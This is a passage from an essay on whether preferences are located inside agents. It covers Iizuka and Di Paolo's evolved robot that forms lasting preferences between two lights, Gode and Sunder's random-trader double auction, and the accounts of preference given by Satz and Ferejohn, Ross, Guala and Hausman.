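per unit of time, where *η* is the connection's learning rate. For the four neurons in between, *p*(*r*) is zero when *r* is between 0.15 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.85. A neuron's incoming connections therefore stay as they are while it fires within either range. Outside the ranges, they change in whatever direction pushes it back. Suppose a neuron fires at 0.45, which is slightly too fast for the lower range. If *η* is 0.5, *s* is 0.8 and *p*(*r*) is −0.4, the connection weakens by 0.16. The neuron then receives less input, and its firing rate falls towards 0.4.

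The idea comes from Ashby, who developed the good regulator theorem with Roger Conant and had earlier built a machine that changed its own settings until its variables stayed within limits.

Iizuka and Di Paolo linked the upper range to light A and the lower range to light B in half of the neurons in between, and reversed the links in the other half. They then bred a population of 60 robots over many generations. A robot scored well if it approached the target light, stayed close to it and kept its neurons firing in the ranges for that light. Some trials had only one light, and others had a second, blinking light that the robot had to ignore.

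### How the robot's preference lasts and changes

The researchers studied one successful robot in depth. They showed it 100 pairs of lights in turn, both steady so that nothing indicated which to approach. After a detour on the first trial, the robot went to one light or the other, and it changed its choice only four times. When the researchers stopped its connections from changing after the 20th or 50th pair, it kept going to the same light for the rest of the test.

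They also swapped the two lights while the robot was on its way to light A, a trip of about 750 time steps. If they did this early on, the robot turned and followed A to its new position. If they did it after about 350 steps, the robot was already so close to A's old position, where B now was, that it moved towards B's strong signal and stayed there.

In a harsher test, the researchers removed A and put B in its place. When they did this early in the journey, the robot did not go to B, even though B was now the only light and the breeding had rewarded robots for approaching any single light. The robot could probably sense B well enough, because it found A when they moved A to B's old position and removed B. When they instead removed A and left B where it was, the robot usually ignored B.

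To measure the preference at a given moment, Iizuka and Di Paolo saved the robot's complete state and restarted it many times from that state with the lights at different angles. From its state at the 20th pair, it went to B in practically every arrangement. From its state at the 50th pair, it nearly always went to A. In between, around the time the preference changed, where it went depended on the arrangement of the lights. They call the robot "open" in this in-between state and "committed" in the other two.

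The surroundings also affected how often the preference changed.

| Where the lights appeared | Average number of changes |
|---|---|
| At random positions, 100 pairs | 1.16 |
| At the same positions relative to the robot, 100 pairs | 0.25 |
| At the same fixed places for an equally long time | 0.039 |

Less variety in the surroundings made the preference more stable, but even with the lights fixed in place, the robot occasionally changed.

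### Is the preference really nowhere in the robot?

Iizuka and Di Paolo conclude that a preference is "not located anywhere in the agent's cognitive architecture". In their view, it constrains behaviour and behaviour also shapes it. The robot's connections affect which light it approaches, what it meets on the way affects its neurons' firing rates, and those rates change the connections. They contrast this robot with ones that have a separate "motivation" module, where a programmer could look up the robot's preference.

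Their own measurements seem to support a different conclusion. Suppose we start one copy of the robot from its saved state at the 20th pair and another from the 50th, and put both in front of the same lights at the same angles. For most arrangements, one copy goes to B and the other to A. The surroundings are identical, so the difference must lie in the robot's connections and the current activity of its neurons. In this respect the robot is like the sea turtles and unlike the ball.

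The preference came from a long exchange between the robot and the lights, but where a preference came from is a separate question from where it is now. Iizuka and Di Paolo give a liking for spicy food as one example of a preference. Someone may acquire it by living in Mexico for ten years and still have it after she moves to Norway.

The same answer can apply to the effect of steadier surroundings. A man who has given up smoking may find it easier to keep to his decision among non-smokers, but this doesn't make them part of the decision. When the robot is in an open state, the angle of the lights determines where it goes. By the researchers' own definition, the robot then has hardly any preference, so even if we say that the surroundings are choosing, this isn't a preference located outside the robot.

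So the experiment supports a narrower claim, that a robot can have a lasting preference even though nobody gave it a part for storing one. It doesn't show whether one part came to store most of the preference anyway. One could test this by copying the robot's connections at the 20th pair into the robot at the 50th, a few at a time, until it started going to B. Needing nearly all of them would mean the preference was spread through the network, while a single connection that was enough by itself would be much like a thermostat's dial.

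The researchers say that their model does not capture an animal's ability to appreciate the value of what it chooses, and that having to impose the two firing ranges severely limits the robot's autonomy. The preference for B was less stable than the one for A, because one or two neurons sometimes fired in the range for A while the robot approached B.

### A market of random traders

The robot's preference, however we describe it, affects what one body does. In Gode and Sunder's market, the order appears only when we add up the actions of many traders, none of whom is aiming for it.

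Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls how the experiment came about. Many people blamed computerized trading for the stock market crash of 1987, so he started a course on it at Carnegie Mellon University, where students wrote programs that traded with one another. The students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Gode wrote one with a single line of strategy. They filled a market with 12 copies of it and got results so good that they spent months looking for a mistake in their software.

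The market was a *double auction*, in which both buyers and sellers can name prices. It had six buyers and six sellers. Every seller had a private cost for each unit it could sell, such as $34 for the first and $46 for the second, and every buyer had a private value for each unit it could buy. Ladley (2012) explains in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that a trade took place whenever a bid and an offer met or crossed, at the price of whichever had come first. All other bids and offers then lapsed and trading started again.

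A random buyer with a value of 100 bid any amount up to 100 with equal probability. A random seller with a cost of 40 asked for any amount from 40 to 200. Gode and Sunder called this limit a budget constraint, and it prevented the programs from trading at a loss. Otherwise the programs had no strategy. They didn't remember earlier prices, and the buyer was as likely to bid 99, for a profit of 1, as to bid 10, for a profit of 90. For comparison, Gode and Sunder ran markets in which random traders could make losses, and markets with human traders, mostly business students.

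They measured *allocative efficiency*, the traders' total gains as a share of the most they could have made together. If a buyer values a unit at 100 and it costs the seller 40, they gain a total of 60 by trading, and the price only determines how they divide it.

| Traders | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 99% | Soon settle near the level where supply equals demand |
| Random, without losses | About 99% | Stay around that level, but vary more |
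| Random, with losses allowed | Roughly 90% or less | Do not settle |

### How the rules sort the traders

A smaller market of our own shows how random bids can produce such good results. A seller has one unit that costs the seller 40. Ann values it at 100 and Bob at 60. The gain is 60 if Ann gets the unit and 20 if Bob does, so a sale to Bob has an efficiency of one third. In each round, all three name a random price under the no-loss rule, and the higher bidder gets the unit if the bid is at least what the seller asks. Otherwise, they try again.

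Bob can never pay more than 60, and even when the seller asks for less, Ann often outbids him. Over many repetitions, Ann gets the unit ten times as often as Bob, and the average efficiency is (10 × 1 + 1 × ⅓)/11, or about 94%. Tossing a coin for the unit would give 67%.

If Bob valued the unit at 90, he would get it about 39% of the time, but each time the loss would be only 10 out of 60, so the average efficiency would still be about 93%. Sunder describes the same trade-off in larger markets. Buyers who value the good much less than others rarely get it, and little is lost when it goes to buyers who value it nearly as much. No trader weighs the size of a loss against its probability, but the rules of the market make larger losses less likely.

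Gode and Sunder worked out how much individual rules contribute to efficiency in a simple model of this kind. Distributing the good at random among many buyers, without using prices, can bring efficiency close to zero. Making bids binding and giving priority to the highest raises average efficiency to at least 75%, whatever the other buyers' values. Letting sellers name prices too raises this minimum to 81% if traders can keep trying, but the minimum is 50% if they have only one round.

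In a related result from 1962, Gary Becker showed that even consumers who choose at random within their budgets will, on average, buy less of something when its price rises. Suppose shoppers with $10 each decide at random how much to spend on apples. They spend $5 on average, which buys ten apples at 50 cents each but only five at a dollar. Their budgets alone produce this pattern, though a shopkeeper who saw only the sales figures might conclude that the shoppers were weighing apples against other things.

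### How much the result shows

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction's efficiency comes largely from its structure, whatever its traders' motives, intelligence or learning. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the so-called budget constraint is not one of the market's rules. If Bob has $100, a market can stop him from bidding more than that, but it can't stop him from bidding $80 for something he values at $60, because nobody else knows what it is worth to him. The refusal to take a loss comes from Bob. Economists call this individual rationality, and Gjerstad and Shachat point out that efficiency fell when Gode and Sunder removed it.

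This seems right, and Sunder's later account partly accepts it. He writes that the no-loss condition is so weak that it is hard to distinguish from a budget constraint, and that he and Gode assume traders have the judgement to avoid losses. His claim that traders need not maximize anything still holds, since the random traders don't.

The objection shows that the experiment removed the traders' attempts to get the best price but left their preferences in place. A program that will pay up to $100 for a unit, and never more, in effect ranks having the unit above having $99 and below having $101. The efficiency figure depends on these rankings, because without values and costs there would be no gains to measure. If we changed Bob's value from 60 to 160, he would usually get the unit instead of Ann, under the same rules. The traders' values therefore work a little like thermostat dials, and the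 rules work like the heater.

The kind of trader affects prices more than it affects efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat compared how widely prices varied within a trading period. The typical standard deviation was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used past offers to estimate how likely a new one was to succeed. The range of random traders' prices tends to narrow during a period. But it widens again in the next period, when all the values and costs are renewed, because the traders have learned nothing.

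Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can differ considerably from the level where supply equals demand if the supply and demand curves are not symmetrical. Duffy (2004) notes in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* that Gode and Sunder also restricted each trader to buying or selling its units in a fixed order, starting with the most profitable. Double auctions do not require this, and Duffy thinks it was quite important to the results. Sunder also reports that efficiency drops when traders operate in several linked markets and hold stocks between them.

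The random traders are therefore most useful as a baseline. If a pattern appears without any strategy, we need other evidence before we explain it by what traders are trying to do. Ladley describes a pattern that the random traders didn't reproduce. Over successive days, the human traders' profits tended to move slightly closer to the levels that economic theory predicts, probably because of memory or strategy.

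### Philosophers on where preferences are

Debra Satz and John Ferejohn's *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994) reaches a similar conclusion about social science. Rational choice theory explains what people do by assuming that they choose the best means to their ends. Satz and Ferejohn argue that the theory often works because of the structure of people's surroundings, not because it describes their psychology correctly.

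The main example is competition between firms. Suppose ten bakeries open in a town. One owner calculates the most profitable prices, another copies her uncle's prices, and a third picks prices at random. After a few years, competition has closed every bakery whose prices were far from the most profitable ones. An economist who assumes that the owners maximize profit will predict the price of bread well, even if most of them have other motives.

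The strongest evidence for their view is that the theory seems to work best where people have little room to choose. It does better with firms in a competitive market than with shoppers, who can make poor choices all their lives and still keep shopping. But we can't learn what a particular baker prefers from an explanation of which bakeries survive. If all her rivals leave town, a baker may start closing at noon to spend time with her children. She probably always wanted to do this, but competition prevented it.

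Don Ross, a philosopher and economist, takes a more thoroughly externalist view in *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* (2005). He builds on Dennett's idea of real patterns and treats preferences as patterns in how behaviour responds to incentives. On his view, economists need not find a matching state in anybody's brain. People often choose inconsistently, and markets and other institutions help make them more consistent. Ross thinks insects are closer to textbook economic agents than whole human beings are.

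A good argument for externalism is that we often can't say what someone prefers without mentioning her surroundings. A woman may prefer a fixed-rate mortgage to a variable one. If nobody had ever invented banks or loans, a woman with an identical brain could not have had this preference, because there would have been no mortgages for her thoughts to be about. This seems to show that surroundings help determine what a preference is for. It is less clear that they are also part of what has the preference, since the first woman would still want a fixed-rate mortgage if every bank closed overnight.

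Guala treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs, and would let very different things have them. His best argument is that economists explain a wide range of cases in the same way. A committee and a shopper may both choose the cheaper of two suppliers and switch when they learn that its goods are faulty, although the committee decides by counting votes and the shopper by thinking it over. Similarly, a wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, although they break for different reasons. If the explanation works equally well for the committee and the shopper, it would be odd to tie preferences to the human mind.

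One worry about defining preferences as dispositions is that this may hide differences that matter. A rat that presses a lever from habit and a rat that presses it because it wants the food behave identically until someone spoils the food. But Guala can answer that their dispositions differed all along, because a disposition includes what the rat would do if it learned that the food was bad.

Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), holds that preferences are mental rankings, comparative evaluations that take in everything a person considers relevant. Like Guala in the example of Tony and the two restaurants, he argues that choices can go against preferences. Romeo, for example, killed himself because he wrongly believed Juliet was dead, but nobody would say he preferred death to a life with her.

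Guala can accept this, but Hausman's view better explains why people change their minds for a reason. Suppose someone reads that her favourite restaurant cheats its staff and no longer wants to eat there. If her preference is an evaluation, we can see why this news would change it, but if it is only a disposition, we need something more to explain why the news was a good reason to change. Hausman's view fits committees and firms less easily, though, because a committee doesn't evaluate anything in the way a person does.

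### What they would say about the ball

All four accounts probably exclude the ball, including the two that look outside the agent. Satz and Ferejohn could compare the hill to a competitive market. If we tip a bucket of balls and wooden cubes onto a rough slope, most of what reaches the bottom will be balls, just as most bakeries that survive competition are profitable. The slope explains this without any psychology. But rational choice theory is about how agents choose among alternatives, and the ball has none. Satz and Ferejohn would therefore have little reason to credit it with a preference.

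Ross would object that nothing works as an incentive for the ball, not even a deeper valley, so attributing preferences to it identifies no pattern that mechanics doesn't already describe. Guala would say the ball has no preferences because it has no beliefs, and Hausman because it doesn't evaluate anything. When we changed the ball, the hill and gravity one at a time, we couldn't find a unique way to divide a preference among them, and on these accounts there was none to divide.

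The robot is harder to classify. Hausman would presumably exclude it as well, since nothing in it compares the two lights and judges one better. Ross might accept it if its choices responded to costs, which we could test by making the route to A longer. For Guala, the answer depends on whether the robot has anything like a belief. When light A disappears, the robot sometimes goes on searching for it, and we could say it believes A is still there. But Iizuka and Di Paolo compare this to babies who look for a toy where they found it before, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. Some psychologists think the babies are only repeating a movement their bodies have got used to, and the robot may be doing the same.
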